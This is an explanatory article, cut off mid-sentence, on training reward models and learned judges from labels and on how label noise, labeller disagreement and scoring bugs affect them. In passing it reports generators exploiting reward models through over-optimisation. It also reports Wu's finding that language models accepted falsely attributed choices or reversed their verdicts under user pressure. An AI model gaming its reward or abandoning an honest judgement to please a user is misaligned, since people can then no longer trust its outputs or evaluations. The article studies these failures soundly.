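# Training a model to judge generated content, and the limits set by its training labels

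## What a learned judge is and how it is trained from labels

A learned judge is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model, the generator, which may write summaries, answer questions, solve mathematics problems or repair software. For each output, the judge returns a verdict, usually a number. Developers train the judge on labels, which are recorded verdicts on single outputs or pairs of outputs. A label can come from a person, a program or another model. Developers use such judges throughout post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained language model into a usable assistant, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues describe in *REWARDBENCH 2* (2025).

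### Why developers train a second model

The true quality of an output is how well it meets the designer's goal, such as being accurate or useful to the person who asked. There is rarely a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is unclear how to write a function of the robot's sensor readings that measures how well the egg is scrambled, and a robot trained on a rough attempt will often score well without scrambling the egg properly.

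Text is no easier to judge. For years researchers graded machine summaries with ROUGE, a program that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that ROUGE scores correlate poorly with what readers think of the summaries. Training a model to imitate human-written summaries does not solve the problem either. The usual objective, predicting the next word, makes no distinction between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and it pushes the model to copy the bad summaries in the dataset along with the good ones.

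People can recognise a good summary, but they cannot grade as many as training requires. According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's plain-language account of the same project, training the summariser required scores for a million summaries, while the whole published set of human judgements held 64,832 comparisons. Even a small experiment can produce more answers than people have the patience to grade. *MatrixReward* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,560 questions, with eight attempts at each question and three passes through the set, which makes 61,440 answers to score.

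Developers collect a limited number of labels and train a model to predict further labels. OpenAI called such a model "only a proxy for human preferences" because it is trained on a small number of comparisons from a narrow range of summaries.

### How the method developed

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots without showing the agents the real score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to pick the better one. A neural network learned to predict their picks, and the agent trained on the network's predictions. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement whose reward nobody knew how to write by hand.

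Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to language by training a model to summarize Reddit posts. Readers preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries. A year later, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, trained a judge without human verdicts, using labels that a program could produce by comparing a solution's final number with the known answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the use of human judgments from summaries to almost anything a customer might type. They trained InstructGPT using about 40 contractors' rankings of replies to 33,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter version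 to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Programs have since replaced learned judges for some tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with fixed rules that checked the answer and its format. It avoided neural reward models because a model may learn to exploit them during large-scale training, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that generates training tasks along with their reference solutions and grading signals. Learned judges are still used for tasks that are hard to check this way, such as writing an essay or giving advice. For those tasks, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training the generator itself to judge responses against a rubric, a written list of criteria. DeepSeek reports that this requires minimal human annotation and yields robust scores.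 However, a model that grades its own work may well overlook the same flaws it overlooked when writing.

### Training a reward model step by step

The classic learned judge is the reward model, which gives each output a single number. Developers usually train it on pairwise preferences and use it to train a generator.

Training a judge starts with collecting outputs to compare. For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues collected summaries from the summarization model being trained, the version it started from, some baseline models and the person who wrote the post. A varied mix helps because the judge can learn from labels only about differences between outputs that someone compared.

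Labellers then mark the better output of each pair. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having labellers rank between four and nine replies at once. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 labelled pairs, but one mistake can affect several of them. A labeller who mistakenly puts the best of nine replies last reverses eight pairs. The overlap between pairs from the same ranking also caused overfitting. When the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones within a single pass. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together.

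A judge is trained from a base model, a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. In both OpenAI projects, the base model had also had some training on human-written examples of the task. Such a model converts a prompt and a reply into a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into a score for every possible next word. Ouyang and colleagues replaced the last layer with what Stiennon and colleagues call a linear head, which multiplies each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results to give one score. The head's weights start at random values, so the scores are meaningless at first. The rest of the network already holds what the base model learned about language, so training on the labels only has to adjust it. The judge can also be a different size from the generator. Ouyang and colleagues used one 6-billion-parameter design for InstructGPT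 models of up to 175 billion parameters, partly because larger reward models could be unstable in training.

Next comes a rule for turning "A is better than B" into an adjustment of the network. Nearly all reward models use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the judge gives output A the score $r_A$ and output B the score $r_B$, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a labeller prefers A at

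$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the label it then received:

$$L = -\ln P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

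Suppose the judge scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The gap is 1.0, and the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is 0.73. If the labeller preferred A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the labeller preferred B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.27, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31.

Training responds to the slope of the loss, that is, to how fast the loss would fall if the gap moved in the direction the label favours. For a label that agrees with the judge, the slope is one minus the predicted probability, here 0.27. For a reversed label it is 0.73. The wrong label pulls nearly three times as hard as the right one, and the disproportion grows with the judge's confidence:

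| Gap between the scores | Loss, label agrees | Loss, label reversed | Pull, label agrees | Pull, label reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

If 73 labellers in 100 prefer A and 27 prefer B, each of the 73 labels weakly raises A's score relative to B's, and each of the 27 strongly lowers it. These effects cancel when A's score is almost exactly 1.0 higher than B's, so the trained judge reproduces the split among the labellers. The formula does not account for whether the 27 have different tastes or have made mistakes.

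After training, the judge can score a new output on its own. But the training loss depends only on the differences between scores, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself, and adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. Developers therefore fix a zero point. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with the answers their labellers had written as demonstrations. The usual test of a judge is pairwise accuracy, the share of labelled pairs in which it scores the preferred output higher. The InstructGPT reward models reached 72.4% with the labellers whose choices they were trained on and 69.6% with labellers whose choices were not in the training data, compared with 50% for guessing.

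### Judges that need other kinds of label

Pairwise preferences suit questions of taste. When outputs are either right or wrong, each can be labelled on its own, and the judge becomes a classifier, often called a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems, which gave them about 750,000 labelled solutions without anyone reading them. After every token (a word or piece of a word), their verifier estimates the probability that the solution is correct. It learned more slowly than a verifier that makes one estimate at the end, but its final verdicts were better. The team guessed that the extra predictions made the verifier rely more on the reasoning rather than just memorise the answers.

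The usual loss for such a classifier is again a negative logarithm, so a confident verdict that contradicts the label produces a large loss. If the judge rates a solution 90% likely to be correct, the loss is 0.11 when the label says correct and 2.30 when it says incorrect. The automatic label doesn't record how the solution reached its answer. As Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge, some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and the program still labels them correct.

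A step-by-step grader, or process reward model, addresses that weakness by scoring each step of a solution. It needs a label for each step, and these are expensive. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), people labelled 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To make better use of the labellers' time, the researchers mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current judge had scored highly, since the judge must have misjudged at least one step in each.

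Others have looked for cheaper labellers. *PRO-Step* (2026) takes step labels for a search-and-answer system from a language model, QwQ-32B, whose labels matched the research team's own on 84% of steps in a small audit. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a mathematical argument into Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs, and labels the step by whether the check succeeds. These labels can still be wrong. In one published example, a step relies on the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The translation referred to this fact by a name that the installed library did not accept, so the check failed and the pipeline recorded a misapplied theorem.

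*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) observes that judges that assess only the final result still dominate. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to their simplicity and the low cost of labelling. DeepSeek dropped process reward models from its R1 work partly because steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and because it is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct.

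Some judges write before they score. An ordinary reward model passes the text through the network once and outputs a number, so it doesn't use the base model's ability to produce text. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained judges to give their verdict as a word, using the same next-word prediction as the base model. Such a judge can work through the solution in writing before giving its verdict, and a developer can run it several times and take a majority vote. When they used these judges to pick among candidate solutions, the share of problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4% on Cobbe's school mathematics set, and from 5% to 45.3% on a set of algorithmic tasks. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, adds that generative judges perform better on unfamiliar data and that people can inspect their reasons. Those reasons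 call for some caution, because the training label often covers only the verdict. A judge can then be rewarded for a sound verdict even if its argument is unsound, much as Cobbe's generator could be rewarded for a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

### Judges that are only prompted

All of the judges so far learned from labels that somebody collected for the purpose. A developer can also skip the collecting, take a general-purpose language model, describe the task in a prompt and ask for a score. The common name for this is LLM-as-a-judge. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which concerns agents that search for sources and write long reports, a prompted judge marks each report from 0 to 4 on every criterion in a rubric. The marks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, go into an average in which each criterion $i$ has a weight $w_i$ for its importance and a mark $s_i$:

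$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A report that gets a mark of 4 on a criterion of weight 3 and a mark of 2 on a criterion of weight 1 scores (3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 4, or 0.875. This weighted average makes up half of the reward used to train the agent. The other half comes from format, citations and use of the search tool.

*MatrixReward* uses one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to write three to five criteria for each question and another, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to judge the answers. Labels still influence the judgments through the models' earlier training. A general-purpose assistant gets its standard for a good answer from the text it first learned on and from the examples, preferences and reward signals used to train it afterwards. Anyone who prompts it to judge therefore relies on those labels, and can seldom inspect them.

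A small judge trained on purpose-made labels can outscore a much larger prompted model, though not on every subject. In 2025, Malik and colleagues tested trained and prompted judges on the same questions, each with four candidate answers. Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters, had the highest average score, 84.1. Google's far larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was prompted, averaged 79.5 but did better on the mathematics questions, scoring 89.8 against 77.6. Newer models have replaced both, but the pattern makes sense because labels can teach a small judge what people look for, while judging a mathematical answer depends more on being able to do the mathematics.

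Prompted judges also apply rules less consistently when given more of them, and stronger general models have not removed this weakness. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a current model from Anthropic, a reply that encouraged a parent to try melatonin on a 10-year-old. The model found a violation when asked only about the rule on regulated advice, but found none when asked about a long set of rules that included it. Every model they tested became less consistent as the set of rules grew, nearly always by becoming more lenient. Further training of the judge and clearer rules helped, but asking for structured reasoning in the prompt did not reliably help.

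Developers first prompted the strongest available models to act as judges, then began fine-tuning models specifically for evaluation, a shift that *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces. Prompted judges now often supply the labels for trained ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has several frontier models score each response against a rubric, takes the median score on each criterion as the label, and trains a smaller judge on these labels without supervising its written reasoning. Taking the median filters out an outlying score from a single model but keeps any mistake that most of the models share.

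### What developers do with the scores

The simplest use of a learned judge is best-of-N selection, in which the generator produces N outputs and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. The generator does not change. With N at 100, Cobbe and colleagues got about the same improvement as they would from a generator 30 times larger.

Developers also use judges to filter training data. They have the generator produce many examples, discard those the judge rejects, and train on the rest. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) does this for software agents. Passing the tests reveals little about how an agent did the job, so a judge uses a rubric to select attempts that show good working habits. A filter's true positive rate is the share of good outputs it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of bad outputs it accepts. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* counts filtering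 as an implicit reward because filtering shifts the data towards what the judge favours, even though the training uses no numerical score.

The most demanding use of a judge is to train the generator directly on the judge's scores by reinforcement learning. The training algorithm makes the generator, called the policy in this setting, more likely to produce high-scoring outputs. Over-optimisation means optimising for the judge's score past the point where true quality stops rising or begins to fall, and it was already seen in OpenAI's summarisers in 2020.

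### True quality, gold standards and label error

A label is wrong if it misstates the content's true quality, which depends on what the designer wants. For example, the labels in *LeanPRM* mark the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench, a public test for step-by-step graders, counts a missing justification as an error only if it undermines the solution. A judge trained on *LeanPRM*'s convention will look too strict under ProcessBench's, even if every label correctly follows its own convention.

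Researchers cannot observe true quality directly, so they use a trusted measure, called a gold standard, in its place. For code, this may be a set of executed tests; in other experiments it is a stronger reward model. For summaries, OpenAI used its researchers' judgments, but warned that this would probably be inappropriate for tasks on which people disagree about the right behaviour. A gold standard is also of little use if it shares the errors under study. *MatrixReward* uses Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both as the judge that trains the generator and as the judge on its four benchmarks, so an answer that the model overrates in training will probably score too high on the benchmarks as well.

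Some label errors depend on what the outputs contain, while random label errors have causes unrelated to the content, such as a slip of the finger or a moment's inattention. Christiano and colleagues built random errors into their loss by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those answers are right by chance, so the loss assumes one wrong label in twenty, even when the choice is obvious. This assumption also reduces the pull of the reversed labels in the table above. At a gap of 4, the pull drops from 0.98 to 0.24, because a random answer can now explain the label without the judge being wrong.

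A systematic label error recurs with some feature of the output. In the Lean example, the same naming fault would spoil the label of every sound step with the same translation. Cobbe's program also makes a systematic error when it credits lucky reasoning. Human labellers can introduce such errors too. OpenAI's labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models trained on their verdicts drifted to the greatest length allowed. OpenAI noted that some of this may have been a fair preference for fuller coverage. To the extent that it was an error, an allowance for random answers does not protect the judge, because a preference for length is as predictable from the text as a preference for accuracy, and the judge lowers its loss by learning either.

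## Where the labels go wrong

Researchers rarely know which labels in a dataset are wrong, because finding out would require a trusted answer for every item. Instead, they usually compare labels with one another. If a pair of outputs has a right answer and two labellers disagree about it, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreement gives a first estimate of error.

### How often labellers agree

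The labellers who supplied InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, as Ouyang and colleagues reported. Two people guessing would agree on 50%. A separate group, whom the team hired without a screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Suppose that every comparison has a right answer and that each labeller misses it with probability $e$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

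$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

An agreement rate of 72.6% then corresponds to an $e$ of about 0.16, or roughly one wrong label in six. The true error rate could be higher, because labellers who share a misconception agree on wrong labels, or lower, because labellers with different tastes can disagree without either making a mistake.

Agreement was lower in Anthropic's early data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the company compared its researchers' verdicts with crowdworkers' on about 320 examples. The two groups agreed on 63%, according to Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Wu infers from this that 10–15% of the labels are noise, which looks low. The formula above gives an error rate of about 25% if both groups err equally often. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers would be wrong 37% of the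 time.

The gap between 73% and 63% is poor evidence that Anthropic's labellers were less careful. OpenAI compared labellers with one another, after giving them detailed instructions and answering their questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic compared crowdworkers with researchers. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not drop workers for disagreeing.

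Agreement also depends on how close the two outputs are. When Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries themselves, they agreed about 80% of the time when one summary was machine-written and the other human-written, but only about 65% of the time when both came from the same trained model. Close pairs are common because developers collect labels on the current generator's outputs. Researchers on an earlier OpenAI project had already warned in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that such pairs have no unambiguous right answer. They agreed on the best of four outputs about 60% of the time, while guessing would give 25%.

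Some of the disagreement over summaries behaves like random error. Single labellers agreed with the researchers on 72% of comparisons, and the majority of three labellers agreed with them on 77%. If everyone, including the researchers, erred independently and equally often, the majority would be expected to agree with them on 78%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that all pairs are equally hard to judge.

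### Mistakes and differences in taste

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two comparisons. In one, the user wants a meeting at 10 AM and one reply changes the time to 2 PM, so a labeller who prefers that reply has made a mistake. In the other, one reply offers practical help and the other offers empathy and reassurance, and labellers can reasonably prefer either. The paper's mathematics nevertheless treats the two cases alike, because it assumes that every output has one true verdict. If that verdict favours the practical reply, a vote for the empathetic one counts as noise. A method that removed all of this noise would also remove the preferences of everyone who wanted comfort.

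Between training and evaluation, developers sometimes change the goal that decides whether a label is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. If a user asks for something dangerous, a label that ranks the compliant reply highest could be correct in training but wrong by the evaluation's criteria.

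Labellers also disagree because developers ask them for one verdict on two different qualities. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave a single overall verdict agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. The team also inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of them when the questions were separate, but fewer than 80% when there was only one. Even with separate questions, labellers disagreed on about a third of comparisons.

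Discussing a comparison can help distinguish mistakes from differences in taste. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95% of the time on the summaries they had discussed, which suggests that many of their disagreements arose because one of them had missed something. Some disagreements may have ended because one researcher deferred to another.

When people want different things, collecting more labels only gives a more precise estimate of how their preferences divide. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too verbose. A reward model trained on both users' labels reflects this division, but its scores do not depend on which user is asking.

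### Noise estimates for public datasets

Published estimates of label error vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab on five public datasets. Cleanlab compares each label with a classifier's prediction and flags the label if the classifier predicts a different one with high confidence.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | What a label records | Share flagged |
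|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | How severe the harm in a reply is | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | How helpful a reply is | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | An overall score for a reply | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | Which of two replies is better | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | Which of two Reddit comments readers favoured | 47.8% |

The team describes no human check of the flags, and the two large figures probably measure something other than mistakes. Anthropic's dataset contains 160,800 training comparisons, while Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples, twice as many. They apparently split each comparison and treated the winner as a good reply and the loser as a bad one. But Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown with it, so both may be good or both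 bad. After the split, a good reply that lost to a better one looks mislabelled, even though the labeller chose correctly. This would help explain why so little is flagged in the three datasets that score each reply on its own.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) instead counts a label as suspect if an independently trained reward model ranks the pair the other way. The reward model agreed with about 75% of the labels in UltraFeedback, so the same dataset appears to be 6% or 25% wrong depending on the test. Removing the suspect pairs improved the resulting generators on almost all benchmarks, which is some evidence that many of those labels were harmful. However, the reward model also learned from labels, and some of its disagreements are its own errors.

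### Judgements that shift

People do not always stand by their own verdicts. Wu adapted a choice-blindness experiment in which psychologists secretly replaced the photograph of a face that a participant had chosen with one the participant had rejected. Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants, and had each pick the better reply in 20 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. After half of the choices, participants had to justify their choice in writing on a new page that showed the reply they had chosen. Four times per person, the page showed the rejected reply instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

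Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four they were shown. One participant had picked a reply that explained Lucifer's title of "morning star" as a reference to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other reply instead, which called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The 91% overstates how many people lost track of what they preferred. Language models sorted the written justifications, and Wu reports checking the results manually. In 42 trials the reasons fitted the swapped reply, but in 69 they still fitted the reply the participant had chosen. Another 71 were too vague to match to either reply, such as "Good response. I like it". Nine people who had never objected to the swapping described it in a questionnaire afterwards. The design also made swaps hard to spot because the page showed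 only one reply, whereas professional labelling platforms often keep both in view.

The experiment shows that a written justification is a weak check on a label, since people will often justify the opposite verdict. It does not show that participants' original choices were wrong, because they made them before the swap. A better indication of label quality is that, in Wu's data, participants' own choices matched the labels in Anthropic's dataset only 56.1% of the time, barely better than chance.

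Wu gave a similar test to fifteen language models from eight providers. Each model chose between two replies and explained its choice. Wu then told the model it had made the opposite choice and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in between 4.1% and 33.0%. The models had an easier task than the people, because their first answer was still in the conversation. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, four became significantly easier to fool. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still caught nearly all the false attributions.

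The models changed their verdicts much more often in response to an opinion. In another version of the test, the follow-up message described the model's choice correctly but said that the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model changed its verdict in 91.4% of trials. Most of the models tested have since been replaced by newer ones, and a developer who records the first verdict sends no such follow-up. But a labelling prompt that reveals which reply someone favours might have a similar effect. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately swapped labels to see how much the errors affected the models' judgments.

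Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched existing datasets for labellers who contradicted themselves. In a dataset called PRISM, they found 44 cases where someone gave identical exchanges scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the assistant's short reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, political scientists' term for answers from people who have no opinion on the question, and another 14 as preferences formed on the spot. In one of those 14, a person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

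Wording also affected the ratings. PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, includes 281 cases in which one person rated two versions of essentially the same request. In 16.7% of these cases, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave the maximum of 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. However, the 281 cases come from only three pairs of requests, and a single researcher decided that each pair was equivalent.

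The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning here, because the measure does not involve rating the same thing twice. For each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy, it is

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

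Raters below the median on this measure of inconsistency scored requests about 13 points more harmful than raters above it, so removing the inconsistent raters shifts verdicts towards "harmful". The verdicts may not become more accurate, because a rater who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones within a theme also scores as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out such raters would produce a better reward model.

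The figure of 18.6% is also hard to trace. In a simulation, the team drew panels of five raters and took a majority vote on each prompt. Panels of consistent raters reversed the overall verdict on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11, but the paper does not show how these counts lead to 18.6%. With five voters, some close verdicts would flip whether or not the raters were consistent. The result is better evidence that majority labels depend on who votes than that 18.6% of them are wrong.

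*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that datasets often lack reliable rater identities, so nobody can follow one person's verdicts over time.

### Limited expertise

A labeller can be consistent and still not know enough to judge. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to mark individual errors in the output of leading systems from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. The professionals ranked the systems in a substantially different order than the competition's crowd workers had, and clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. Expertise may not explain the whole difference, because the professionals also used a more detailed method and saw each passage in its full document. From 2021, the competition's test of automatic metrics used professionals' error marking as a standard.

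Training appears to matter for chatbot labels too. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with annotators hired from the general public on 209 pairs of replies. The trained group matched an AI labeller's verdicts 64% of the time and the outside group 44%. Guessing would give about 33%, because annotators could prefer either reply or call them equal. The AI's verdicts can be wrong, so the trained group may have been more accurate or may only have judged more like the AI.

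*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) compared people and a model more extensively. In that study, 468 crowdworkers judged 900 assistant replies, with about five people judging each reply. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the average crowdworker scored 0.320 against the mean of the others, while OpenAI's model o3 scored 0.583 against the crowdworkers' mean. When the researchers read the disagreements, they tended to side with o3 and suspected that the crowdworkers had lacked knowledge or time.

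### Labels made by machines

Many developers now avoid human labellers. Lambert notes that collecting human preferences is slow and expensive, and that teams new to the method often use AI feedback instead. A model's labels can be fairly accurate when there is a known answer to compare with. For *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), GPT-4o mini marked whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, and master's students in technical subjects checked its work against reference answers. The students agreed with 90.9% to 94.8% of the labels, depending on the problem set, and disputed the rest.

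The steps of a solution usually have no answer key. One widely used way to label them is to cut the solution off after a step, have a language model finish it several times, and count how often it reaches the known final answer. In the simplest version, the step counts as good if at least one of $K$ continuations succeeds. If each continuation has a chance $q$ of succeeding, then

$$P(\text{step labelled bad}) = (1-q)^K$$

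Suppose $K$ is 8 and the step is sound but the problem is hard. A weak model that succeeds one time in ten will label the step bad 43% of the time. A stronger model that succeeds half the time will do so only 0.4% of the time. But a stronger model is also more likely to recover from a false step. If it does so in one attempt out of five, it will label that step good 83% of the time.

The label therefore measures whether a particular model can still reach the answer, which depends only partly on whether the step is right. Sampling more continuations makes a false step more likely to pass, because one recovery is enough. Some developers instead use the share of successful continuations as the label. Extra samples then reduce random error, but the label still measures the same model's ability.

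Judgements about instructions and quality are less settled than mathematics, and a model's interpretation of the task affects the labels it produces. For *CompOrca* (2026), a language model checked a large set of training examples five times and flagged replies that did not comply with the request. Any two passes agreed on about 98% of the examples, but mainly because most replies were plainly compliant. Each pass flagged around 3% of the examples, but all five flagged the same reply in only 1.28% of them, so 52% to 60% of the flags from any single pass were not unanimous.

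Voting over several passes reduces this variation but keeps any interpretation that the model applies every time. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled a sample with the same prompt, it agreed with only 19.5% of the unanimous flags. Most disagreements were over replies saying that the input did not support an answer, which DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually accepted as compliant. On a separate human-labelled set, it caught only 8.7% of the replies that people considered noncompliant. A judge trained on either model's labels would learn that model's standard for when a reply may decline to answer.

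UltraFeedback shows how widely one model's judgments can spread to other models. According to *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, the dataset contains more than a million pieces of feedback from GPT-4 on 250,000 conversations. *When Data is the Algorithm* reports that people agreed with the dataset's preferences only 59–68% of the time. GPT-4 scored replies separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, but developers often train on a version that reduces these scores to one preferred and one rejected reply. *Helpful or Safe?* notes that when helpfulness and safety conflict, this version has to favour one of them. The chatbots Zephyr-7B and Tülu 3 learned from preference data of this kind.

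### A scoring fault in UltraFeedback

A label can also go wrong after the labeller has finished. GPT-4 had given each UltraFeedback reply a written critique and an overall score in addition to the four separate scores, and Zephyr's developers used the overall score to decide which reply was preferred. Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, sorted the examples by that score while preparing its own chatbot, Notus, and found that some replies with the highest score, 10, had highly negative critiques. Argilla reported the bug and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples.

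Bad replies were getting the top score, a systematic error that a judge could learn. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* adds that the preferred replies with high overall scores seemed to come from less powerful models.

For Notus, Argilla replaced GPT-4's overall score with the average of its four separate scores, and the preferred reply changed in around 30,000 of about 63,000 examples. Wu blames the bug for this change, but it affected only about 2,000 examples, so most of the difference must come from the switch to the average. The two measures often favour different replies, and either could serve as the label.

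Changing nearly half of the preferred replies made little difference to the chatbot's test results. Argilla trained Notus directly on the preferences, without a separate reward model, using almost the same recipe as Zephyr. Notus won 91.4% of its comparisons on the AlpacaEval benchmark, and Zephyr won 90.6%. On the MT-Bench benchmark, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr scored 7.34.

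## What the judge learns from faulty labels

A judge can be more accurate than its labels. If one label in five is wrong, a judge that memorised each label separately would be wrong at least one time in five. A trained judge instead fits one set of weights to many thousands of labels, so an error in one label can cancel an error in another. Whether the errors cancel depends on whether they follow a pattern that the judge can learn.

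### Random errors

Let $P$ be the probability that a labeller who never slips prefers output A to output B. Suppose that a slip reverses the recorded label with probability $e$, whatever the outputs contain. The record favours A if the labeller prefers A and does not slip, or prefers B and does:

$$P_{\text{obs}} = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = e + (1-2e)P$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$P_{\text{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

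If $e$ is below 0.5, the factor $1-2e$ is positive, so the output that most careful labellers prefer also gets most of the recorded labels. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the other output gets most of them.

The errors do shrink the margin. With $P = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, A wins 74% of the recorded labels instead of 90%. In the Bradley-Terry model, the score gap that best fits a pair is the log-odds, $\ln(P/(1-P))$, which falls from 2.20 to 1.05. A cannot win more than 80% of the labels even when it is clearly better, so the best-fitting gap for a pair cannot exceed ln 4, or 1.39. Wide gaps therefore shrink more than narrow ones, and one score per output can no longer fit every pair exactly. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by the same amount, the errors cut each of those gaps to 1.05 but cut the gap between A and C from 4.39 to 1.34. The judge's scores can only approximate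 these three gaps, but they still rank A first and C last.

Pairwise accuracy depends only on which reply the judge ranks higher, so a judge can be right more often than the people who labelled its training data. If each labeller is right 80% of the time, the majority of five is right 94% of the time and the majority of nine 98%. Few datasets have nine labels for each pair, but a judge can pool evidence across similar pairs. If thousands of comparisons pair a reply that answers the question with one that dodges it, the judge will learn to favour the reply that answers, even if a fifth of the labels favour the other.

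This takes more data when good and bad outputs are hard to tell apart. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied methods that train a generator directly on preferences, as Argilla did for Notus. They proved that the share of misordered pairs stays near zero as long as the flip rate satisfies

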